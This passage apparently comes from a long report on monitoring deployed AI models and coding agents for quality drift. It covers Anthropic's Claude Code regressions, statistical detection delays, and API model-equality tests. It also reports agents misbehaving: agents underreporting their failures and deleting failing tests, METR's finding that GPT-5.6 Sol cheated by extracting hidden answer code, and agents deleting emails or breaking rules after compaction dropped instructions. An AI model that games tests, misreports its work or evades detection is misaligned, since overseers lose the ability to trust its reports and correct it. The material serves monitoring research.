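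Anthropic was already using most of the tools described above. It normally ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers make spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these checks didn't reveal the faults sooner.

Its evaluations were noisy, and Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. If a bad token appears in 5% of answers and the model corrects itself in four out of five of those, the test score falls by only one point, although users still have to read all the confused answers. With the token-selection fault, the same prompt could also work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the fault.

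Privacy rules limited what engineers could read, particularly when users hadn't submitted the conversation as feedback, so they knew about complaints but often couldn't see the exchange they needed to reproduce. Fixed tests avoid this problem because the operator writes the questions, but they detect a fault only if one of the questions triggers it.

Each fault also affected different models and platforms at different rates, and many users noticed nothing. Routing was "sticky", so a conversation that reached the wrong server usually stayed there, which concentrated the harm on particular users. About 30% of Claude Code users during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Their reports seemed to contradict those of users whose requests went to the right servers.

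Anthropic also had no clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, it didn't immediately suspect the load-balancing change it had made that day. A dated log that included routine server changes would have shown the two events together.

More specific measurements could probably have found two of the faults without judging the quality of answers. The operator could have counted short requests sent to the long-text servers and, for the character fault, unexpected scripts in English answers. Suppose these scripts normally appear in one answer per 100,000 and a fault raises this to one per 1,000. Each answer then provides an average of about 0.0036 nats of evidence, nearly as much as when an error rate rises from 5% to 7%. If false alarms occur on average once every 100,000 answers, the Lorden bound gives a detection delay of about 3,200 answers,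 which a service with millions of users produces very quickly. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process, but it is easy to choose what to count once somebody knows the symptom.

### Three changes to Claude Code, March and April 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a new series of complaints to three changes in Claude Code's *harness*, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. This time the model and the servers were working normally.

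| Change | Introduced | Reversed or repaired | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Fault that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The lower effort setting and the erased reasoning overlapped for 12 days. The length instruction came six days after the reasoning fault was fixed, so some users would have seen Claude Code improve and then get worse again.

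The *effort* setting controls how long the model reasons before it answers. At the high setting, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen, so Anthropic made medium the default. In internal tests, medium had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic therefore knew about the fall in quality before the release, but it took 34 days to learn that users didn't think the shorter waits were worth it.

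Anthropic announced the change in a message inside the program, but according to Fortune (2026) many users complained that the message wasn't prominent enough. One user, replying to a post by Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had noticed the change only when quality "nosedived" and thought he had lost a day's work because of it. Anthropic then added clearer notices, but most users still kept the default.

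The fault that erased earlier reasoning came from an attempt to save time and tokens. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation, so the model can later see why it made an edit. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of its decisions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

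This fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which a short test wouldn't include. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

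A side effect might have revealed the problem sooner. Each time the software dropped old reasoning, the service could no longer reuse the stored version of the conversation and had to reprocess more of it. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast. An operator could monitor the share of each conversation that it has to reprocess, which it can measure immediately without reading the conversations.

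The length instruction limited the model to 25 words between tool uses and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks and found no decline. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) concluded that the original tests had been too narrow. It also reported a user's claim that the instruction was still in place after Anthropic said it had been removed.

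The length instruction lasted four days, but this isn't a fair measure of Anthropic's normal speed, because its engineers were already searching for faults when the instruction was released. Anthropic had begun investigating complaints in early March. At first it couldn't distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and it couldn't reproduce the problems in its tests or its own use of the product. Anthropic says the repairs were possible because users sent reports and examples that engineers could reproduce. A software executive quoted by LeadDev pointed out that Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks after the first change.

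### The session logs from AMD

The most detailed public complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chip company AMD. According to VentureBeat (2026), she posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 2 April 2026. She titled it *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*.

The data came from Ben Vanik, as *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) explains. His version of the analysis, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool uses between 30 January and 1 April. Claude wrote the text from his logs.

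| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool uses | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A program can make these simple counts while the work is going on. They support the complaint that Claude Code had begun to edit code before understanding it. The explanation is much less certain. Laurenzo argued in a post that the model began reasoning less in February, and Vanik estimated that the typical length of its reasoning had fallen by 67% by the end of that month. He also linked the decline to a change in March that hid the reasoning from users.

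Cherny replied that this change affected only the display, and that missing text in the stored logs had probably affected the analysis. He named two other changes that could have reduced reasoning. When Opus 4.6 launched on 9 February, the model began setting the length of its own reasoning, and in early March the default effort went down.

The logs have weaknesses as a baseline. Vanik had lost most of his January records, and the "good" period contains only about 1,160 edits, compared with more than 14,000 in each later period. During the good period, the weekly number of files read per edit had already dropped from 21.8 to 6.3. Vanik also changed how he worked. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, but in early March he began running five to ten or more across ten projects. Running more sessions on different tasks could change how often an agent reads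 files, even if the agent stayed the same.

The count from Vanik's script is weaker evidence than it looks. The script used a list of phrases to catch the model trying to stop early, asking for unnecessary permission or denying responsibility for an error. It caught 173 such cases in 17 days after 8 March and none before. But Vanik had added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the script would naturally find more cases in the period those incidents came from.

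The timing doesn't fit Anthropic's explanation very well either. The largest fall in files read per edit came in February, before any of the three changes that Anthropic later identified. *Thinking Depth Regression* reports that Cherny then examined sessions that already used high effort. The model had invented facts on turns where it did no reasoning, and he suspected that it was allocating too little reasoning to them. Anthropic's April account doesn't include this among its three causes. So there may have been a fourth problem, but Vanik's logs can't separate its effects from those of the new model and the change in his work.

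Weaker evidence came from BridgeBench, a test of how often models make things up. Its operator announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. But according to VentureBeat, Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, noticed that the earlier score covered six tasks and the later one 30. On the six tasks in both runs, the score had gone from 87.6% to 85.4%, which could easily be chance.

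Users can also perceive declines and improvements that haven't happened. In the Hacker News discussion of MarginLab's test, the operator of another AI product said that its heaviest users always complained of decline, even when all his statistics showed otherwise. He said that several times he had announced an improvement before it was live, and users had immediately praised the return of the old quality. Complaints are therefore a reason to investigate, especially when they rise suddenly, but they can't measure how much worse a system has become.

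### Promises made in 2025 and results in 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised three improvements. The table compares them with what happened about six months later.

| Promise in September 2025 | What happened in March and April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluations that distinguish working systems from broken ones more reliably | The evaluations didn't reproduce the complaints at first, and only a broader set found the 3% drop |
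| Continuous quality tests on the live service | Anthropic could immediately rule out a fault in the model's servers, but the faults were in Claude Code |
| Faster tools for investigating users' reports | Finding the cause of the erased reasoning still took more than a week |

Anthropic may have kept its promise to run continuous tests and benefited from them, since it quickly ruled out some possible sources of the fault. But a test that sends single questions to the model can't reveal a fault that appears only after an hour's pause in a long session with a particular program. To catch such a fault, tests have to run the same public version of the whole product that customers use, and include long and interrupted sessions.

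Anthropic's new remedies in April 2026 address this gap. The company said that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the program's standing instructions. It would also use soak periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. In 2025 Anthropic had described releases to small groups as part of its normal process, so it had presumably not applied them consistently to changes of this kind.

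A gradual release with a control group would have suited the length instruction well. For the reasoning fault, Anthropic would also have had to compare sessions by how long they had been idle, because averaging over all sessions would have diluted the difference. A gradual release would have helped less with the effort setting, where the main question was how users valued a better answer against a shorter wait.

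### How customers can detect a changed model

A customer who suspects that a provider has changed a model can test it through the *API*, the interface that programs use to send it requests. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes how to test whether responses from the API and responses from a trusted reference could have come from the same distribution. The reference responses can come from the original model if it is open, meaning that anyone can download its files, or can be ones the customer saved earlier if the model is closed.

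Suppose a model asked to pick a number from 1 to 10 chooses 7 in 40% of its replies, and a changed version does so in 30%. A customer needs about 350 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The replies are very short, so they cost little. If the provider used the changed version for only a tenth of requests, the customer would need about 100 times as many replies.

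*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a method that needs only one API response per prompt. The customer must be able to run the reference model. They run it several times on each prompt and work out where the API's response ranks among the results. If the models are identical, every rank is equally likely. Over 100 prompts, about 10 API responses should fall in the top tenth, though this typically varies by 3 through chance, so 25 would be strong evidence of a different model. Because no prompt repeats, a provider would find it harder to recognise the test and answer it with the genuine model. The researchers tried the method on an API substitute for Gemma 2 that was *quantised*, meaning that it stored the model's numbers less precisely to save memory.

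Other methods identify which model is answering. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes LLMmap, which uses eight specially designed queries to distinguish 42 model versions with more than 95% accuracy. Eight queries cost almost nothing, but an error rate of up to 5% could give a customer who tests daily a false alarm every 20 days. If the errors were independent, raising the alarm only after two mismatches in a row would extend this to more than a year. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes another low-cost test, for customers who reach a model through an intermediary that might substitute a different one.

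Identifying a model doesn't show whether the provider has altered it. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* points out that a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the name, and may still consider it the same model. Methods for telling models apart average out the variation within each model, which can hide such a change.

Log probabilities are more sensitive. Some APIs return the logarithm of the probability the model gave each token, so the customer doesn't have to estimate that probability from many replies. Suppose a change lowers the probability of one token from 60% to 58%. Detecting this by counting how often the token appears would take about 9,500 replies from each version. The logarithm falls by 0.034, and if it normally varies by about 0.02 between identical requests, six requests to each version would be enough.

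*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) found that such tests could detect a single step of additional training. However, the tests need log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned them.

A test this sensitive will also detect harmless changes, such as a move to different chips, so the customer still needs a fixed test to find out whether the answers have got worse. The customer also has to test the product it uses. In March 2026, tests through Anthropic's API would have shown no problem, because only Claude Code and two related products had changed.

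## Why open-ended agent work gives weak feedback

The amount of feedback an agent's work produces varies widely, depending largely on the task. A customer who suspects that a model has changed can ask it the same short question thousands of times, but nobody can repeat a month of software maintenance that way.

One hypothetical agent handles refund requests for an online shop. It reads each request, looks up the order, applies the shop's refund policy, and then pays or refuses. Another hypothetical agent maintains a software project by fixing bugs, adding features and updating the libraries the project uses.

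| Condition for quick detection | Refund agent | Maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody can measure the outcome | The policy and the order determine the right payment | Tests cover some of the program's behaviour, but not how easy the code is to change |
| The outcome is unambiguous | There is usually one right answer | Many different changes would be acceptable |
| The outcome arrives early | Most complaints come within days | Test results come within minutes, maintenance costs after months |
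| There are many outcomes | 1,000 requests a day | 20 tasks a day |
| The agent doesn't hide or alter outcomes | Some customers accept a wrong refusal without complaint | The agent writes the code, often some of the tests, and the report on its work |
| The baseline is stable | The policy changes occasionally | The tasks, the tools and the code itself change all the time |

Some of the refund agent's errors go unreported too. A customer who receives too much money rarely complains, so the shop needs random audits to find overpayments. But an auditor can check a refund in minutes, and if the shop scored all 1,000 requests a day, it could detect a rise in errors from 5% to 7% in about three days.

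### Twenty tasks a day

Suppose somebody can tell whether each of the maintenance agent's 20 daily tasks succeeded, and the team accepts one false alarm per 100 days. The false-alarm interval is then 2,000 tasks. For a rise in failures from 5% to 7%, the Lorden bound gives

n = ln 2,000/0.00377 = 2,016 tasks

or about 100 days. An alarm that late is nearly useless, because the team will probably have changed the model or its instructions in the meantime.

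As with the audits, the team could lower the CUSUM threshold until false alarms actually come every 100 days, which cuts the expected delay to about 19 days. But if real falls of this size happen once a year, nearly four in five alarms will be false, and someone has to read long records of the agent's work to check each one. The team also needs about 1,800 tasks, or three months, to measure a baseline failure rate of 5% to within one percentage point.

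Large drops in performance are much easier to detect. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 20%, the bound is 54 tasks, which the agent completes in less than three days.

A company that supplies the same agent to many projects could pool their results, but this would make it harder to detect a fault that affects only one project's tools. The company that supplies the underlying model may not see whole tasks. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company can group requests into sessions for its own product, Claude Code, but has no reliable way to do this for requests that customers' agents send through its API.

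### A changing mix of tasks

As users come to trust an agent, they may give it harder work. Its failure rate then rises even though the agent has not got worse, just as the email sorter's error rate rose when customers wrote longer messages.

The opposite shift can hide a decline. Suppose the maintenance agent fails 5% of small tasks and 25% of large ones, and 10% of its tasks are large, so its overall failure rate is 7%. Then it gets worse and fails 6% of small tasks and 30% of large ones. Users react by doing most of the large tasks themselves, so only 4% of the agent's tasks are now large. The overall failure rate is still about 7%.

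Usage data suggest that the mix of tasks can change quickly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Over those seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent deploying, configuring and running software rose from 14% to 21%. The combined share for writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. The estimated value of the average task, based on freelance marketplace prices for similar work, rose by 27%. Because the work changed this much, a failure rate measured in October would be a poor baseline for April.

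The usual remedy is to compare tasks of the same type, but the maintenance agent has too few of each type. If the team splits its 20 daily tasks equally among four types and still wants only one false alarm per 100 days across all four, detecting the rise from 5% to 7% in one type takes about 400 days by the Lorden bound.

Users also supervise an agent differently as they gain experience. In Anthropic's autonomy study, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does between one user message and the next.) Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.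 A team that treats interruptions as a warning sign could therefore mistake a growing share of experienced users for a decline in the agent. For example, if all turns came from new users and half then shifted to experienced users, the interruption rate would rise from 5% to 7% without any change in the agent.

The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, which Anthropic suggests was partly because the number of users doubled and partly because people returned to more tightly defined work after the holidays. Someone who saw only the chart might have concluded that the agent had become less capable.

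### Many acceptable results

There are many ways to make a program start faster, and some of them use more memory or make the code harder to read. A team needs a grader for such work because it can't score the work against a stored answer. The grader's mistakes make a decline slower to detect.

This problem affected Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions. A model read each transcript and judged whether the user had achieved their goal. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes or explicit confirmation from the user. When users showed at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 91% to 92% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only 28% to 33% were verified successes. In about six out of ten of these sessions, the user either achieved only part of the goal or left no hard evidence of achieving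 all of it.

A monitoring team could get different alarms from these two measures. Verified success also depends on users' habits. Managers had slightly higher rates of verified success than software engineers, and Anthropic suggests that they may be more likely to say when they get what they asked for. If users stopped thanking the agent, verified success would fall even if the work was as good as before. The researchers couldn't observe whether anyone went on to use the code.

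### Costs that appear months later

Code can pass every test and still make later changes harder, a problem programmers call *technical debt*. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) traces the term to Ward Cunningham, who in 1992 compared shipping code that isn't quite right to taking on a debt, with interest due at every later change. The study examined 465 code changes written by agents and found that a quality score designed around human maintainers was also associated with the token cost of having an agent review the code.

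Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, tested whether agent-written code is harder for an agent to work on later. They removed the contents of some functions from real software projects and had an agent rewrite them, keeping only versions that passed all the tests of existing behaviour. The agent then did a further task, such as fixing a bug, once with its own code in place and once with the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it succeeded less often with its own code, by up to 13.1 percentage points. The researchers ran each task only once per condition, and the smallest comparison covered 16 tasks.

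Standard measures of code complexity mostly failed to explain the difference. Small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. A team that monitored only complexity scores could therefore miss this kind of decline.

In another experiment, the harm from building on agents' earlier work came mainly from faults that tests could catch. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave agents 100 sequences of three real changes to Python projects. The agents attempted each later task twice, once starting from the human developers' code and once from their own earlier work. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work. The gap was 14 points when all the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass.

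Two-thirds of the agents' starting points already failed some of those earlier tests. When the inherited code passed them all and the next task wasn't already solved, the disadvantage disappeared. But the agents never saw these tests. In an ordinary project, the same faults would stay hidden until somebody wrote a test for them or a user ran into them.

The experiments give conflicting results on whether code that passes its tests still causes problems. This may be partly because the tasks differed in size. The typical change in the second experiment altered 17 lines in one file, whereas Patel and colleagues found their largest drop on a benchmark with longer edits across several files.

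Either way, the evidence arrives late. Suppose a new version of the maintenance agent starts leaving faults that raise the failure rate on later tasks from 40% to 45.6%. The Lorden bound is about 1,200 tasks, or two months at 20 tasks a day, and those two months start only once new tasks build on the faulty code. By the time of the alarm, the agent will have made more than a thousand changes, some on top of the faults.

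Studies of ordinary projects are less controlled but have found similar results. Patel and colleagues cite analyses from 2025 and 2026 in which code on GitHub became more repetitive, and people rewrote it more often, as AI assistants spread. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) cites a comparison in which AI-generated code had 63% more "code smells", patterns that often indicate deeper problems. It also describes research in which development sped up, then slowed as warnings and complexity built up.

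A team can't learn much about its own agent from these averages. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined code from five agents after it had become part of real projects. On several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from human programmers. Switching agents could therefore raise or lower maintenance costs, and the team would find out only months later.

### Several changes at once

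If the maintenance agent starts to fail more often, the model is only one possible cause. In the same month, the team may have edited the agent's instructions and connected a new tool, and the layout of a website the agent uses may have changed. The agent's memory, the notes it keeps between tasks, will also have grown. Rao and colleagues list such changes to the agent and its surroundings as a complication of monitoring agents. They also report that logs are often scattered across several systems, which makes it harder to reconstruct what happened.

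A team could test each change with a staged release, but distinguishing a failure rate of 7% from one of 5% would take about 2,210 tasks for each version. At 20 tasks a day, split between the two versions, that is about 221 days. If four changes might affect one another, the team has 16 combinations to compare. It also can't undo a change to somebody else's website. Even Anthropic, with far more traffic, needed weeks to separate the effects of three overlapping changes to Claude Code.

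A better model can also make a particular agent worse. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams that had agents in use. They found that an agent's instructions, tests and surrounding software become tied to one model's behaviour, so a newer model can break a working agent. Some teams therefore keep an old model running alongside the new one.

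Memory can change an agent's behaviour without a new release. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, argues that groups of agents may gradually move away from their intended behaviour over long use, and proposes an index of 12 measures to track this. The paper reports a fall in task success from 87% to 51%, but this result comes entirely from simulations, so a team can't use it to estimate how often deployed agents decline in this way.

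### When the agent influences the evidence

Many teams learn about an agent's failures partly from the agent's own reports. Suppose the maintenance agent fails 5% of its tasks and reports four out of five failures, so the logged failure rate is 4%. After an update, it fails 8% of its tasks but reports only half of the failures, so the logged rate is still 4%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent that stops checking its work will also report fewer failures.

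An agent can also score well without doing the task. It might delete a failing test, or write code that returns the right answer only for the cases the tests cover.

Such behaviour can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

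| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been most informative about the model's limits. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It also says that the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so editing a test could change the result.

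A monitoring team that scores agents automatically faces the same problem. If a new version cheats more often and the scorer doesn't detect it, the measured success rate goes up.

A fall in detected cheating is also hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had caught and shared examples. METR says it could become more concerned if future models behaved badly much less often, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

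### How long tasks amplify small faults

So far, long tasks have seemed only to make monitoring harder. But they can also make a small fault easier to see. If a task has 100 steps, every step has to succeed, and the steps are independent, then

chance of success = (reliability of each step)¹⁰⁰

When an agent's reliability per step falls from 99% to 98.5%, its success rate on 100-step tasks falls from 37% to 22%. At 20 tasks a day, with one false alarm per 100 days, the Lorden bound on the delay in detecting this fall is 154 tasks, or about eight days. If each task had only one step, the same fall in reliability would take nearly a year to detect.

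The argument is correct if one bad step ruins the task, but agents often recover. For instance, when a program fails to run, the agent can read the error message and correct the code. The next table shows what happens if the agent repairs some of its bad steps before they do harm.

| Share of bad steps repaired | Success before the fall in reliability | Success afterwards | Tasks needed | Days at 20 a day |
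|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 22% | 154 | 8 |
| 80% | 82% | 74% | 407 | 20 |
| 95% | 95% | 93% | 1,460 | 73 |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic, because a company is unlikely to rely on an agent that fails most of its tasks. It is also close to the earlier example in which failures rose from 5% to 7%. Recovery makes the agent much more useful but also removes most of the amplification. The extra mistakes still use time and tokens, so they may show up in a record of the agent's steps before they affect its results.

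Users repair mistakes too. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, about 80% of those that ran into clear trouble, such as errors or failed tests, still ended in at least partial success when the user had intermediate or better knowledge of the task, compared with 60% for novices. A team of experts might therefore keep getting good results from an agent that is getting worse by correcting it more often.

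Real steps aren't independent either. If most of the bad steps occur in a few hard tasks that would have failed anyway, a fall in reliability has less effect on the overall success rate. Many agents also run for far fewer than 100 steps. *Measuring Agents in Production* found in a survey that 68% of deployed agents carried out at most ten steps before a person intervened. If an agent can't recover from a bad step, the same fall in reliability lowers success over ten steps only from 90% to 86%. At 20 tasks a day, that drop would take about 37 days to detect.

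### Agent work that gives fast feedback

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues describe coding agents as a rare case of agent work that produces quick and clear results, because a compiler and a set of tests can check it almost immediately. Teams whose agents handle insurance approvals, by contrast, may learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's treatment.

If a project has tests for everything its users care about, and the agent can't edit those tests, the maintenance agent becomes more like the refund agent. Each failed test also points to a particular fault, so the team can start repairs without waiting for enough failures to confirm a trend. The experiment by Pan, Zhang and colleagues suggests that such tests would also prevent much of the delayed harm. They recommend that an agent check that all earlier tests still pass before treating a change as complete.

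Many projects don't have such tests. For 108 of the 300 real changes in that experiment, the original developers had left no test that could distinguish the new behaviour from the old, so the researchers had to write their own. Running more tests also doesn't make up for a shortage of tasks. One mistake can make dozens of tests fail, so 500 tests on one code change don't produce 500 independent outcomes.

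### How teams evaluate deployed agents

*Measuring Agents in Production* gives the most detailed account of what teams do in practice. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and ran a 47-question survey of people who build agents, which received 306 valid responses between July and October 2025. Of these, 86 concerned agents in production or in a pilot with real users.

| Method of evaluation | Share of deployed agents |
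|---|---|
| People check the outputs | 74% |
| A language model grades the outputs | 52% |
| Fixed rules check the outputs | 42% |

Respondents could choose several methods. Only 31 answered this question, so sampling error alone means the true value of the first figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The sample also leans towards the researchers' professional networks and towards companies willing to talk.

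In the interviews, 15 of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a set of tasks with expected results. They relied instead on A/B tests, users' comments and monitoring of the live system. One reason was the effort required to build a benchmark, as teams in regulated fields had spent months collecting and labelling examples. In the survey, 26% said they had no meaningful baseline, such as existing software or human work, to compare their agent with.

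Every interviewed team that used a language model as a grader also had people review some of the outputs. In some cases, experts checked the answers that the grader scored with low confidence and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters for monitoring because experts would otherwise miss any mistakes that the grader marked as correct with high confidence. Human review can provide fast feedback if somebody records and counts the corrections, but the published figures don't include how many teams do this or how long they take to notice a decline.

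People also seem to be less involved in complex work. For its autonomy study, Anthropic had Claude classify 998,481 actions that agents took through its API. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where results are unusually easy to check. Anthropic notes that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take a lot of effort.

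Researchers have paid little attention to drift in medical agents. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (Vatsal, Dubey and Singh, 2026) reviewed 49 studies published between October 2023 and June 2025 and found that all but one (about 98%) lacked a working method for detecting and correcting drift. Many of these agents were at an early stage, and a prototype has little need for a drift monitor until a hospital starts to use it.

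## What can be measured while agents work, and how fast faults were found

An agent may take 1,000 steps a day to finish only 20 tasks, and its software can log every step. These logs are available long before anyone knows whether the work was good, but like other proxies, they need checking against later outcomes.

Measurements taken while agents work can reveal two kinds of drift. In *drift within a run*, the agent behaves differently late in a long task than it did at the start, for example because it has lost an instruction. The next run starts with the full instructions again. *Drift across runs* develops over days or weeks, perhaps after a new model version.

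A team can easily mistake the effect of longer tasks for a decline in the agent. Suppose an agent breaks one of its user's rules in 1% of the early steps in a run and 5% of the late ones. If a tenth of all steps come late in a run, the overall rate is 1.4%. If users then assign longer tasks, so that 40% of steps come late, the rate rises to 2.6% although the agent is the same. The team should therefore compare steps from the same stage of a run.

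### Instructions lost during a run

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. When a run's history approaches this limit, the harness usually has a model summarise the history, and the agent continues from the summary. Programmers call this *compaction*.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but added "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the software summarised it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without giving it permission to delete anything. The agent never deleted an email before the summary in any of the 100 sessions, but did so afterwards in 30 of them.

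Only 25 of the 100 summaries still contained the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. If the software had compared each summary with a saved copy of the user's instructions, it could have given a warning before any email was deleted in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. It would also have given warnings in 47 sessions where the agent deleted nothing, but these would do little harm because the software can put the instruction back.

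Even when the next message repeated the instruction, the agent deleted emails in 13 sessions. Wang and colleagues describe one session in which the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. In each simulated session, the agent was given a rule, did some harmless work, and then received a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final action, for example by reading the recipient's address, so no grader had to judge it. No model broke a rule when it had the full session history. After the history was summarized once, the models broke the rule in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

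For 81 sessions, Chen had three model graders decide whether the rule was still in the summary. By majority vote it was there in 18 sessions, none of which had a violation. In the other 63, the violation rate was 40%. (One grader classed every rule as missing, so its votes carried no information.)

A further test with GLM-5.1 suggests that the violations happened because the rule was missing from the summary. The model obeyed the rules throughout a long, unsummarised history. It broke the rule 60% of the time when the summary left it out, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. GLM-5.1 also broke rules in 53% of sessions when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, compared with 7% when it worked from its own. An operator who switches to a cheaper model for summaries can therefore make an agent worse without changing the agent's own model, so changes to the summarising model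 belong in the change log.

Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one company, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety rules such as not deleting a live database. Models often follow the general rules without being told to. A standard safety test that covers only those rules could miss most of the increase.

Chen's percentages don't measure how often deployed agents break rules, because every session ended with a request to break one and the summaries were deliberately short. Violations fell from 28% with a 15-word limit on summaries to 7% with a 300-word limit. Violations also did not increase when the rule was in the standing instructions, which the software does not summarize.

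### Why the final score can miss a lost instruction

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) varied how often the software summarised an agent's history during long research and programming tasks. This made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. An agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but it can't recover a rule that appeared only in the conversation if a summary omits it.

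One benchmark asked agents to rebuild an existing program under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no submitting work derived from the original. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and two after the tenth. Losses accumulate because each summary builds on the one before. However, the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed began before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain how it started.

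In 44 real programming sessions, users gave 269 instructions. The next summary left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A test of the finished program would mostly check the instructions about what to build.

Overall, these summaries kept 81% of the instructions, whereas Wang and colleagues found an average of only 17% in a larger set of tests. Their tests mostly used smaller, open models to write the summaries. They also inserted the instructions into artificial histories, some made from more than 100 unrelated chats, which probably makes an instruction easier to lose.

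Final scores can fall when an agent's history is compacted. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) used tasks that an agent had completed without compaction. When a model summarised the history partway through, the success rate was only 68.5%, even with the best summariser. Some of this loss may be chance, since an agent that has completed a task once may fail it the next time. Still, a team can't assume that compaction is harmless or that any harm will show up in the score.

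### Signals from the agent's steps

| Signal | When it arrives | What it shows about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Check of the final state | At the end of the task | Whether the required result exists, but not how the agent reached it |
| Rule checked at every step | Within seconds, or before the action | A definite breach, but only of rules that somebody has turned into a test |
| Repeated actions | Within minutes | The agent may be stuck, or may have good reason to read a file again |
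| Retries after errors | Within minutes | The agent is making mistakes, or a tool is out of order |
| Cost per task | At the end of the task | Wasted effort, harder tasks or more careful work |
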